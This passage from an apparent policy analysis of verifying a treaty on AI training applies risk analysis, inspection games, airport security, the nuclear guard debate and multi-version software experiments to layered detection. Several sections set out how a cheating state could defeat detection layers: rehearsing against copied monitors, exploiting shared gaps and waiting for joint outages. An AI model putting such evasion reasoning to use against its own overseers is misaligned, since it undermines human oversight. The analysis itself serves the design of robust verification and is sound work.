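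Suppose the inspectors can add a third layer. A generalist misses 20 per cent of the two large types and 60 per cent of small runs, or 24 per cent of random violations overall. A specialist misses 70 per cent of the large types but only 10 per cent of small runs, or 64 per cent overall, so it is much worse on its own. But the state has a 43 per cent chance of getting a small run past all three layers if the third is the generalist, and a 7 per cent chance if it is the specialist. The specialist is also the better addition against random violations, of which the three layers would miss 2.7 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent with the generalist.

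Even rates by type are averages over the plans within each type, and a state can look for the plan within a type that is hardest to detect. Against Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, a state might start with whichever of their 20 families of disguise the classifier detects least often and find a variant that is even harder to detect, or it might invent a new family.

### Whether a deliberate act has a probability

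People have long disagreed about whether to drop the probabilities of attack. Littlewood and Strigini defend them because the system's owner is uncertain about what an attacker will do and when. They recall a similar dispute over software, which fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur, though those conditions are unpredictable. Since many intrusions happen only once, the probabilities measure strength of belief instead of long-run frequency.

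Littlewood and Strigini concede that the comparison with accidents breaks down after an intruder's first success, because the intruder may then use the same hole intensively until somebody closes it. They therefore suggest the average time to the first successful intrusion as one measure of security. A treaty may not last long enough after a first successful violation for measures of later ones to matter.

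After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies set their counterterrorism priorities with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors and does not help agencies allocate a defence budget. He also argued that assigning probabilities directly to the acts of intelligent opponents can produce ambiguous or mistaken estimates. He favoured a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind.

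The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had by then applied the probabilistic method to bioterrorism. Its first assessment, finished in 2006, covered 28 disease agents. Dozens of experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a particular target or pathogen, much as engineers estimate the probability that a reactor valve will fail. DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work, and the Council's committee unanimously found it unsuitable for managing risk.

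Five of the committee's members explained one of their reasons in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They point out that the method multiplies many small probabilities and so makes each threat look small. Had experts used it before September 2001, they would have given low probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as weapons, and the risk would have seemed insignificant. This is not entirely fair to the method, because any one scenario is improbable if described in enough detail, and an analyst can add the scenarios up. The stronger part of the objection is that the hijackers chose their target rather than drawing it from a distribution. Parnell and colleagues therefore want models that calculate the attacker's best action instead of requiring an expert to guess its probability.

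The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes such a model in three stages. DHS first chooses its defences d, on a scale too large to hide. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack a that does most damage. DHS then limits the damage with whatever measures m its earlier choice has made available, such as a vaccine it has already bought. The defender's problem is to find

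min over d of [ max over a of ( min over m of expected damage ) ].

The committee calls this model very conservative and defends it because it prepares the defender for the worst possible attack. The model also assumes that the attacker wants to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise. If the attacker has some other aim, the defender does better than the calculation predicts. A cheating state is unlikely to care only about passing every layer, because it also wants the forbidden model soon and at a tolerable cost. The maximum over all plans therefore probably overstates its chances.

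Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) answered the critics in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They agreed that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt to defensive measures, and proposed game theory and other tools to deal with that. But they held that every probability depends on the analyst's current state of knowledge, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from storms or machinery in this respect.

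Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disputed this last claim with small invented cases. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. He carries out the third, so disclosing the ranking has made it wrong. A second attacker, unsure what will work, takes the ranking as advice and attempts the attack ranked first, so any ranking would come true.

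Secrecy does not solve the problem, as another case shows. An attacker has two plans, and everybody knows that plan A would succeed with probability 30 per cent and plan B with probability 60 per cent. Either plan kills a million people if it succeeds undefended. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 for one plan only, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will use B and recommends spending the whole budget on defending against it. But if the attacker can find out for certain beforehand whether B would work, he will use B if it would (probability 60 per cent) and turn to A if it would not. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

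The attacker's investigation is much like rehearsal, and the probability of each attack depends on what he can investigate. If he can investigate only B, he uses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. If he can learn nothing useful, he uses B for certain. If he can investigate both and prefers A when both would work, he uses A with probability 0.3, uses B with probability 0.42, and gives up with probability 0.28. Brown and Cox point out that the best-informed attacker is the least dangerous in this example, because he learns that some attacks would fail. A state that rehearses thoroughly and finds no gap may likewise decide not to cheat.

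A defender who does not know which investigations the attacker can carry out can't choose among these sets of figures. Brown and Cox recommend keeping all of them and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across the sets is smallest. This is less extreme than preparing for the worst attack, because it considers only the probabilities that fit what the defender knows.

Brown and Cox also give an invented record in which past success rates would lead a defender to strengthen the wrong defences. Attacks of type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B 11 per cent, but A looked more dangerous only because trained attackers had nearly always used it. Trained attackers succeeded in 50 per cent of their A attacks and 91 per cent of their B attacks, and ordinary attackers in 5 and 10 per cent. Stronger defences against A would push both groups towards B, where each succeeds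 about twice as often. Inspectors who study past violations run the same risk if the most capable states happened to favour one method of cheating.

An opponent can also choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high enough, so his average success rate depends on his patience. In a verification regime, two layers might each be out of order for one random hour in a hundred, and both at once for one hour in 10,000, or a little under an hour a year. A one-hour violation at a random time would rarely coincide with a joint outage, but a patient state that could see the outages would wait for one. An hour is too short to train a large model but might be long enough to remove some chips from a building.

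Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that the toy examples would scale up to real analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also cited an evaluation of an American system for predicting political crises. Its designers aimed for 80 per cent accuracy and found that a naive model could come close by relying largely on whether a crisis was already under way. Such a model misses the start of every new conflict, just as a forecast that a compliant state will go on complying would miss its first violation.

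Brown and Cox make the stronger argument on the general claim, but they do not deny that a defender can model what an attacker may learn. The defender in their example could calculate the probabilities of attack, 0.4 and 0.6, because he knew that the attacker could investigate B but not A. Inspectors will rarely know as much about a state's research.

Most of the dispute concerns Q, the probability that the opponent chooses a given plan, rather than θ. Inspectors can still estimate θ by experiment, running a particular disguise many times and counting how often a current probe misses it. Littlewood and Strigini's advice to measure each layer by type of attack therefore still holds, even if their weighted sum does not. Inspectors can also make some of their own choices at random, so that the state can't be sure which plan is best on a given day.

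### Effort and parts that fall together

A real state has neither perfect knowledge nor unlimited time, and a second layer may add to its work without stopping it. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that the internet relied on to find addresses, any one of which was supposed to be enough. Wrecking the premises of all 13 would take nearly 13 times the effort of wrecking one. An attacker who had taken over many other people's computers could flood all 13 with traffic for little more effort than flooding one. If corrupting one server could subtly corrupt the rest, the 13 would be weaker than a single server, because the attacker could begin with whichever was easiest. A treaty would face this last problem if every layer sent its alarms through one office, where a single corrupt official could suppress them all.

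In the million-plan example, a state with copies of both layers could test every plan on the first and then test the 1,000 survivors on the second, which would take about a million trials. If it had to beat only the first layer, it would find a working plan after about 1,000 trials. The second layer therefore multiplies the work by about 1,000, although it lowers the chance of eventual success only from certainty to 63 per cent. If the state could beat the layers one at a time, with a separate disguise for each, it would need at most 2,000 trials.

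Whether the state can find a case that both layers miss depends on how long each trial takes. If each trial takes a day on real equipment, a million trials take more than 2,700 years and 2,000 trials take five and a half. If the state can simulate both layers in software at one trial a second, a million trials take less than twelve days. A layer that is hard to simulate may therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that the state can copy.

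Measurements of attackers' effort are scarce. In *On the Effects of Diversity on Intrusion Tolerance*, Bessani, Obelheiro and colleagues (2008) studied how much safer a service would be if it ran on two different operating systems and an intruder had to defeat both. They concluded that the probability of an attack can't be estimated from public data, because incident reports are limited and attacks on one network may not resemble those on another, so they counted published vulnerabilities instead. For most pairs among seven operating systems, a tenth or less of one system's vulnerabilities also affected the other. They inferred that a pair would suffer at most a tenth as many intrusions as a single system.

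That inference assumes that intruders exploit shared vulnerabilities at the same rate as others. If they exploited the shared ones nine times as readily, half of all intrusions would use them, and the second system would prevent only the other half. An intruder who knew that the target ran both systems would look only for shared vulnerabilities. Of the 21 pairs of systems, 19 had at least one reported shared vulnerability between 1999 and 2007.

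Bessani and colleagues worked on systems that tolerate intrusions by running several copies of a service and comparing their outputs. Such systems usually behave correctly as long as fewer than a third of the copies are compromised. This threshold treats all groups of the same size alike, whether or not one attack could plausibly reach the whole group. Cryptographers use a more general model called an adversary structure, which lists the sets of parts that an opponent might corrupt together. A system is secure if it withstands the corruption of any one set on the list.

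The idea suits layered verification and needs no probabilities. For each evasion plan, the inspectors note which layers would catch it if nobody had tampered with them. The regime catches the plan unless some set on the list contains all of those layers. Suppose one local firm maintains both the power sensors and the network monitors, so the state could corrupt both by bribing the firm. The state might also frighten its employees, which would spoil both the staff interviews and the whistleblower programme. Assuming the state can't safely do both, the list has two sets. A plan that only the power sensors and network monitors would catch then succeeds, but one that only the power sensors and interviews would catch fails, because no single set contains both layers. A rule that assumed any two layers might be corrupt would count the second plan as a success for the state too, and the inspectors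 might spend money on a problem they don't have.

The list has to be right, because a state will look for the connection that the inspectors failed to record. If the firm that maintains the sensors also supplies the interpreters for the interviews, the first set should have three members, and the second plan also goes undetected.

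## Random checks, hidden layers and deterrence

A state can choose the plan most likely to succeed only if it knows which layers it will face. Inspectors can withhold that knowledge by making some of their choices at random. Game theorists have studied how to do this since their first work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the results and treats inspection as an extension of an ordinary statistical test, which is used to decide from uncertain evidence whether something has happened. In an inspection game, the event in question is the choice of another player, who has taken the test into account.

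### A secret coin toss

An agreement might leave a state two possible evasion plans and give the inspectors two verification layers. Layer A catches plan 1 with probability 0.9 and plan 2 with probability 0.1, and layer B has the reverse probabilities. If the inspectors can run only one layer and the state knows which, the state can use the plan that layer usually misses and succeed nine times out of ten.

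The inspectors do much better if they toss a coin before each check and keep the result secret. Whichever plan the state picks, half the time it meets the layer that is good at catching that plan, so the chance of detection is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5.

The toss has to be fair. If inspectors used layer A 60 per cent of the time, they would catch plan 1 with probability 0.58 but plan 2 with only 0.42, so the state would use plan 2. With a fair toss, the state gains nothing by switching plans. *Technology Strategies for Homeland Security* (2009), a RAND paper on terrorism, more generally recommends defences that still work after the attacker has adapted over attempts to make every target impenetrable.

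Running both layers on every check is better still. A plan succeeds only if both layers miss it. If the layers work independently, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the inspectors catch either plan 91 per cent of the time. The gain depends on the layers having different weaknesses. Two layers that both resemble A would catch plan 1 99 per cent of the time but plan 2 only 19 per cent of the time, and the state would use plan 2. One layer chosen by a secret coin toss is therefore a better defence than two layers with the same weakness, and needs half as many checks.

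Randomness does nothing about a shared gap. If each layer always misses some third plan, a coin toss between them misses it too.

### Visits that the state can see

Inspectors also choose when to look. von Stengel (2014) generalises a game that Melvin Dresher devised in 1962, in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The smallest case has two months and one inspection. Suppose the state gains 1 if it cheats undetected, loses 1 if it cheats while the inspector is there, and gets 0 if it complies.

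If the state can't see whether a visit has taken place, the inspectors can pick the month by a fair coin toss. The state then faces a 50 per cent chance of detection in either month and gains nothing on average from cheating. But a state usually knows when inspectors have been to its data centre. It can wait through the first month, then cheat without risk in the second if the visit has already happened and comply if it has not. This earns it 0.5 on average against a fair toss.

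The inspectors' best reply is to visit in the first month one time in three. Cheating at once then gives the state an expected gain of ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. Waiting gives it the same, because one time in three the inspectors have already used their visit and the second month is unguarded. Saving the inspection is worthwhile because an unused one still protects later months, though the state keeps its advantage of ⅓.

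That advantage comes from the fixed budget. If the inspectors toss a coin every month to decide whether to visit, they still make one visit on average over the two months, but a visit in the first month no longer rules out one in the second. The state faces a 50 per cent chance of detection whenever it acts, and its average gain is zero again. The workload is uneven, however, because the inspectors go twice in a quarter of the two-month periods and not at all in another quarter.

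### The deterrence threshold

A 50 per cent detection rate would be far too low for a safety system, but it may be enough to deter a state from cheating. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the inspected party to obey the rules. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a violation if the inspected party expects to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them.

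Let G be what a state gains from undetected cheating, L what it loses if caught, and p the probability that the inspectors catch it. Complying is worth 0. Cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is negative when

p > G / (G + L).

The threshold is 25 per cent if the loss is three times the gain, and 50 per cent if the two are equal. The next table rearranges the formula to show, for each arrangement of the two layers, how large the loss must be before cheating is no longer worthwhile.

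| Arrangement | Chance of catching the state's best plan | Cheating does not pay if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, known in advance | 10% | 9 × G |
| Two layers with the same weakness | 19% | 4.3 × G |
| Secret coin toss between A and B | 50% | 1 × G |
| Both A and B on every check | 91% | 0.1 × G |

With L = 3G, the coin toss deters but the two similar layers do not. The inspectors do not need to check every time, because using both layers on a random 28 per cent of occasions gives a detection rate just above 25 per cent, which is enough to deter.

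Safety engineers need much lower failure rates than inspectors do, because the threat of a fine does not make a pump more likely to start. They can reduce accidents only by reducing the failure rate itself, and Eckhardt and Lee's calculation of seventeen versions aimed at less than one failure in a billion. A detection layer that misses 9 per cent of violations may still prevent all of them if the state would lose enough by being caught. Diversity is then sufficient when the probability of detecting the hardest-to-detect plan is above the deterrence threshold. For L = 3G, a third layer that raises detection of every plan from 91 to 99 per cent changes no decision, while one that raises detection of the hardest-to-detect plan from 19 to 30 per cent leads the state to comply instead of violating.

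The threshold can also guide how inspectors divide visits among several sites. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) analyses this problem with limits on the effort available. For example, a state might have ten data centres, where visits always uncover a violation. If cheating at the largest centre would gain the state as much as it would lose if caught, inspectors must visit that centre in at least half of all months. If the gain at each of the nine small centres is only a ninth of the loss, visiting each in one month out of ten is enough. The total is 0.5 + 0.9, or about 1.4 visits a month, compared with five if every centre had the same odds of a visit as the largest.

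Inspectors may be tempted to save money once a state has behaved well. If a visit costs 1 unit and an undetected violation does 10 units more harm than a detected one, a visit is worth making only when they think the chance of cheating is at least 10 per cent. They would therefore stop visiting a state that never cheated, and the state would then start cheating. With L = 3G, the equilibrium is for the state to cheat in one month out of ten and the inspectors to visit in one month out of four. The inspectors can prevent this cheating by committing in advance to visit in 26 per cent of months, whatever they come to believe. They pay for slightly more visits, but the state no longer has a reason to cheat. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus and colleagues use the term "leadership" for announcing a strategy and committing to it. The inspectors can publish the odds as long as they keep the result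 of each draw secret.

### Penalties, beliefs and leaks

The 25 per cent threshold assumes that a penalty follows detection. Other governments may doubt the evidence, or may need the violator's help with something else. If they punish only a quarter of the violations that inspectors detect, and the state otherwise keeps its gain, even the 91 per cent arrangement gives a 23 per cent chance of punishment, which is below the threshold. Better layers can raise that chance to 25 per cent at most. Past that point, money spent on diversity would do more good if it made the evidence harder to dispute.

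Detection can also come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements that have a critical time, the longest interval within which inspectors must find a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. For a forbidden AI model, that time might end when the state finishes training and copies the model somewhere safe. If inspectors catch the state after that, it loses L but keeps G, so cheating is deterred only when p exceeds G/L. With L = 3G the threshold rises from 25 to 33 per cent, and if G is larger than L, no detection rate is high enough to deter cheating.

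Nobody can measure G and L for a state, and the gain from a powerful AI model might seem enormous to a government that fears falling behind. If it values the model at twenty times the penalty, the threshold is above 95 per cent and the arrangement with both layers is not enough. This is the best reason to build in more diversity than a moderate estimate of G requires.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because states that comply get punished too. If a regime catches the best plan 20 per cent of the time and L = 3G, cheating pays. Adding a useless layer that raises an alarm at random one time in five, and penalising every alarm, raises detection to 36 per cent, above the 25 per cent threshold. Cheating is still the better choice, because a state that complies now loses 0.6G on average, while a state that cheats loses 0.44G. Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by investigating each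 alarm before anyone imposes a penalty, if they can tell a false alarm from a true one.

Deterrence also assumes a state that weighs these quantities and acts on the result. It depends on the detection rate the state believes in, and officials who have rehearsed a plan successfully may trust it too much. An agency that breaks the agreement without its government's knowledge may care more about its own budget than about sanctions on the country. Such violators will sometimes cheat even when the expected penalty outweighs the gain, so inspectors need a detection rate high enough to catch violations they fail to deter.

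A secret layer can catch a violator but can't deter one. If the state knows about layer A but not layer B, it expects plan 2 to fail only 10 per cent of the time and goes ahead. Layer B then very probably exposes it. If the inspectors had announced B, the state would have complied, which is the better outcome if the purpose is to prevent a dangerous model from existing. However, announcing a layer lets the state practise evading it. A government also seems very unlikely to agree to unknown devices in its own data centres, though it might agree to let inspectors choose at random, and without notice, which records or chips to examine.

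The results of the coin tosses also have to stay secret over time. Suppose the state learns the result one day in ten. If it must act on a particular day, the leak lowers its chance of detection only from 50 to 46 per cent. If it can wait for a day when it knows the result, its chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, the same as if the inspectors had never tossed the coin.

### Layers at airports

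Aviation security is the best-known use of layers against people who look for a way round them. People often defend it by multiplying the layers' miss rates. ABC News' *Just How Secure Is Airline Security?* (2005) compared each measure to a slice of Swiss cheese in which holes take up as much as 30 per cent of the surface. Four such slices, placed at random, would let through fewer than one bullet in a hundred. Kair (2010), in *A layered approach to security*, made a similar claim for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), where he was a senior official, but warned that the adversary adapts and will "engineer around static defenses". This weakens the case for multiplying the miss rates, which treats attackers like bullets that hit the slices at random. Stewart and Mueller use a system reliability model to estimate how far security measures reduce the risk to aviation. Engineers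 use such models for systems that nobody is studying for weaknesses, so the estimates may be about right for an attacker who knows little about the layers and too optimistic for one who has studied them.

RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) summarises a study by Brian Jackson, Tom LaTourrette and others that questions simple combination for another reason, which is that layers can change each other's performance. Some achieve more together than the sum of what each would achieve alone, while others interfere and provide less security together than separately. In RAND's example, checkpoint screening agitates passengers, which hides the signs of suspicious behaviour that officers are watching for. The first layer then raises the second layer's miss rate, so multiplying rates measured separately underestimates the combined miss rate, even for a single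 known plan. Staff interviews at a data centre could suffer in the same way if intrusive searches had already made every employee nervous.

RAND also examined trusted-traveller programmes, in which passengers who pass a background check get lighter screening. It found that security can improve even if some attackers get into the programme, as long as many people join and screeners spend the time they save on everyone else. With 1,000 travellers and 500 thorough checks, screeners who choose at random check half of the travellers. If 600 travellers join and screeners check only 20 per cent of them, they can check 95 per cent of the other 400. If one attacker in five gets into the programme, screeners check 80 per cent of attackers overall. That figure is an average, and an attacker who is certain of admission faces only a 20 per cent chance of a thorough check, as would a state whose clean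 record qualifies it for lighter inspection. The full report, RAND's *Efficient aviation security* (2012), has a chapter on how security shapes adversaries' choices, with air marshals as its example. Marshals travel in plain clothes and on only some flights, so they are a hidden and selective layer.

It is hard to establish whether any of this deters attacks. Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough?* (2017) reports that the US Government Accountability Office criticised the TSA for being unable to judge how far its layers deter attacks. One reason, according to Neeman, is that attacks on aviation are rare, so there is little to count. American officials ran roughly 4,000 covert tests and 8,000 smaller assessments of airport security in the 2015 fiscal year, but such tests measure detection, not how many people decided against trying.

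### When more guards make a site less safe

After September 2001, American nuclear plants came under pressure to hire more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire for three reasons. A larger force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers, and one insider may defeat all the others, which he treated as a common-mode failure. Guards may also shirk, each relying on the rest. Managers who feel well protected may overcompensate by taking more risks.

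The insider problem is easy to put into numbers. If each guard alone stops an attack 75 per cent of the time, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being an insider who can disable the whole force, one guard gives 71 per cent protection, two give 85, three give 84 and four give 81. The best force has two people. (A 5 per cent chance is high, but the smaller the figure, the larger the force at which protection starts to fall.)

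Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other's performance and should not be treated as independent parts, but disagreed with Sagan about the size of the effect. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards every guard's effectiveness is zero. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent or 5 per cent of its current value. The table gives the resulting protection if an attack fails whenever at least one guard stops it.

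| Guards | Subtract 15 points each | Multiply by 0.85 each | Multiply by 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, because facilities around the world employ large forces and their managers evidently do not see effectiveness collapse at six. He also argued that a larger force may persuade guards to stay when they might otherwise run away, thinking the attackers would outgun them. With more people, a facility can require that nobody works alone at a critical post, as the rules for handling nuclear weapons do. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, but one among twenty probably is not. However, he added that rushed hiring means longer shifts and weaker background checks, and that some evidence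 suggested this was happening at American plants.

Neither man had data on how strong these effects are. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security force using Sagan's assumptions and found support for two of his three reasons. Insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse, but overcompensation did not make extra guards counterproductive. Such a simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but the size of the effect depends on the inputs. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that the exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed. They later collected cases together. Their guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41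 per cent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

The objection applies only partly to layers of verification. A current probe works the same whether or not a network monitor is running, but the analysts who read the probe's output might be less careful if they assume that the interviewers would notice anything serious. Each layer also adds people who could be bribed, and an insider in one layer can do far more harm if that person also knows the schedule of random checks for the others.

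Bunn proposed measuring how protection changes with the size of the guard force, using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already held with weapons like those in laser tag. But he noted that defenders know when a test is under way, so they probably shirk less than usual. A treaty inspectorate could reduce this problem by hiding mock violations among the real data without telling the analysts, and counting how many they miss as it adds layers.

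## Experiments with independently written programs

Sagan and Bunn had no measurements to settle their argument about guards. Computer programs are easier to study, because a researcher can ask many people to write the same program, run all the versions on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. Nobody in these experiments was trying to make the programs fail, but the published tables are detailed enough to work out how well someone who was trying would have done.

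### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Knight and Leveson described the best-known of these experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from a specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points that represent radar echoes and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

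Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, but let them use any reference books. They accepted a program once it got 200 random test cases right. They used different cases for each program, so that a single set of tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The test was realistic but not severe, since a program that fails once in 1,000 inputs would pass it about four times out of five.

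Between May and September 1984 they ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the output with that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, ending with the launch decision, and any discrepancy counted as a failure. They reckoned that each input represented the kind of unusual event that a real radar might meet every ten minutes, so a million inputs correspond to about twenty years of use.

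The programs were very good individually: six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The difference gives a z-score of 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

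Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them. One common fault arose in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of it and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

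Programs that contain the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the specification required. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

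Knight and Leveson also asked the students which parts of the problem they found hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, still wrote a program that had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence did not hold for this problem, and they advised engineers to put off using N-version programming where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

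### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avižienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen in the 1970s, objected strongly, and so did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They called the experiment a casual class project without the disciplined process that N-version programming requires. The students had worked alone during a term, the entry test had only 200 cases, and the specification was six pages long. In the critics' own flight-control experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams worked in six languages from a 64-page specification. Only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

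Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered these points one by one. The UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, so it left the teams less room to differ. Nobody at UCLA had tested whether failures were independent, and counting identical faults is no substitute, because many of the coincident failures in the 27 programs came from faults with no obvious connection, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. As for quality, the average failure rate of the 27 programs was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment. (They conceded that this comparison might be unfair, because the 100 inputs in that experiment may have been chosen for difficulty.)

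They also doubted that more testing would have removed the shared faults. In a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. A plausible reason is that testers overlook the same cases as programmers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a reactor-protection experiment in which mistakes arising from the specification made up 12 of the 104 faults found in total but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the individual programmers' mistakes but left most of those arising from the specification, which can mislead several teams at once. Inspectors who test their layers only against disguises they have thought of should expect a similar result.

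Joseph objected to the scoring, arguing that two wrong programs can outvote a correct one only if they give the same wrong answer, so a test on which two programs fail differently should not count against them. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no usable output has also failed. This dispute can't arise with one-out-of-N detection, because two layers that miss a violation always give the same output, which is no alarm. However, Knight and Leveson's count includes errors in both directions, and only a failure to raise an alarm is a miss. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor programs that never coincided because one program could err only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0. If 1 means an alarm, the first program's fault causes only false alarms, which don't help a cheater.

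Bishop suspects that the anti-missile problem exaggerates the dependence between failures. It joins many conditions with "or", so a wrong answer about one condition changes the result only when all the others are false. Both programs receive the same input, so their hidden errors are exposed at the same times. If the other conditions are all false once in 100 inputs, two programs whose internal errors are independent will fail together 100 times as often as their separate failure rates predict. He estimates that this effect could raise coincident failures in the anti-missile programs by a factor of ten to a hundred, and calls the problem "something of a 'worst case'". This may reassure builders of flight software more than inspectors, because a monitor that raises an alarm on any one of many signs has the same "or" structure. Failing to detect one sign matters only when a violation shows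 none of the others, which a cheater will try to arrange.

### The NASA experiment and its successors

NASA then funded and led a larger experiment, in which sixty programmers at four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program. The program decides which of several acceleration sensors are faulty and calculates the aircraft's acceleration from the rest. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The team included both Knight and his critic Kelly. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the team reached the same conclusion as they had, that the failures were not independent.

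Published figures differ on how much voting helped. Knight and Leveson's reply, which drew on a report not yet in print, gives an average failure rate of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold improvement. Bishop later put the improvement at only four-fold, citing what he calls a statistically unbiased estimate. He attributes the lower figure to many near-identical faults in the programs, caused by misreadings of the specification or of the problem. The benefit also varied widely with the three versions chosen. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the possible triples, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, while a tenth reduced the failure rate by 20 per cent or less.

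Two of the faults were dissimilar but still often made programs fail together. Both were in the part of the program that identifies faulty sensors, and when a sensor changed from working to faulty, both programs tended to produce a burst of failures, for different reasons. Under a treaty, the state would have some control over events like this. It could replace a power supply or reorganise its network on a day of its choosing and see whether several layers fail together.

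The critics' best evidence came from a later experiment at the University of Iowa and Rockwell, in which Lyu and He used stricter rules for communication between teams and much heavier testing. Bishop reports that 7 of the 12 programs had no known faults after the first acceptance test and 11 had none after the second. He also reports that after the first test an average triple failed about a thirteenth as often as a single version. Good process evidently reduces the number of shared faults but, as Bishop accepts, it has not made the remaining failures independent. His own case for diversity depends on the chance that most versions have no relevant fault.

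That argument applies even more strongly to one-out-of-N detection than to voting, because one faultless layer stops every evasion plan, however hard the state searches. In the NASA experiment, 10 of the 20 versions had no known faults. A random triple had an 89 per cent chance of containing at least one such version, and a 50 per cent chance of containing at least two, the majority that voting needs. Six of the 27 anti-missile programs never failed, which gives a random triple a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. A short program can be entirely correct, but no one expects a current probe or staff interview to be faultless.

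### Reading the tables from the cheater's side

Knight and Leveson published the number of failures that each Virginia program shared with each Irvine program. Suppose that every program is a layer, every input an evasion plan and every failure a miss. The table then shows how much a cheater would gain from a copy of one layer. (The calculations that follow are not theirs.)

Version 8 failed on 323 inputs and version 20 on 936. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3, but version 20 also failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on. In these tests, inspectors who already relied on version 8 would have gained nothing by adding version 20.

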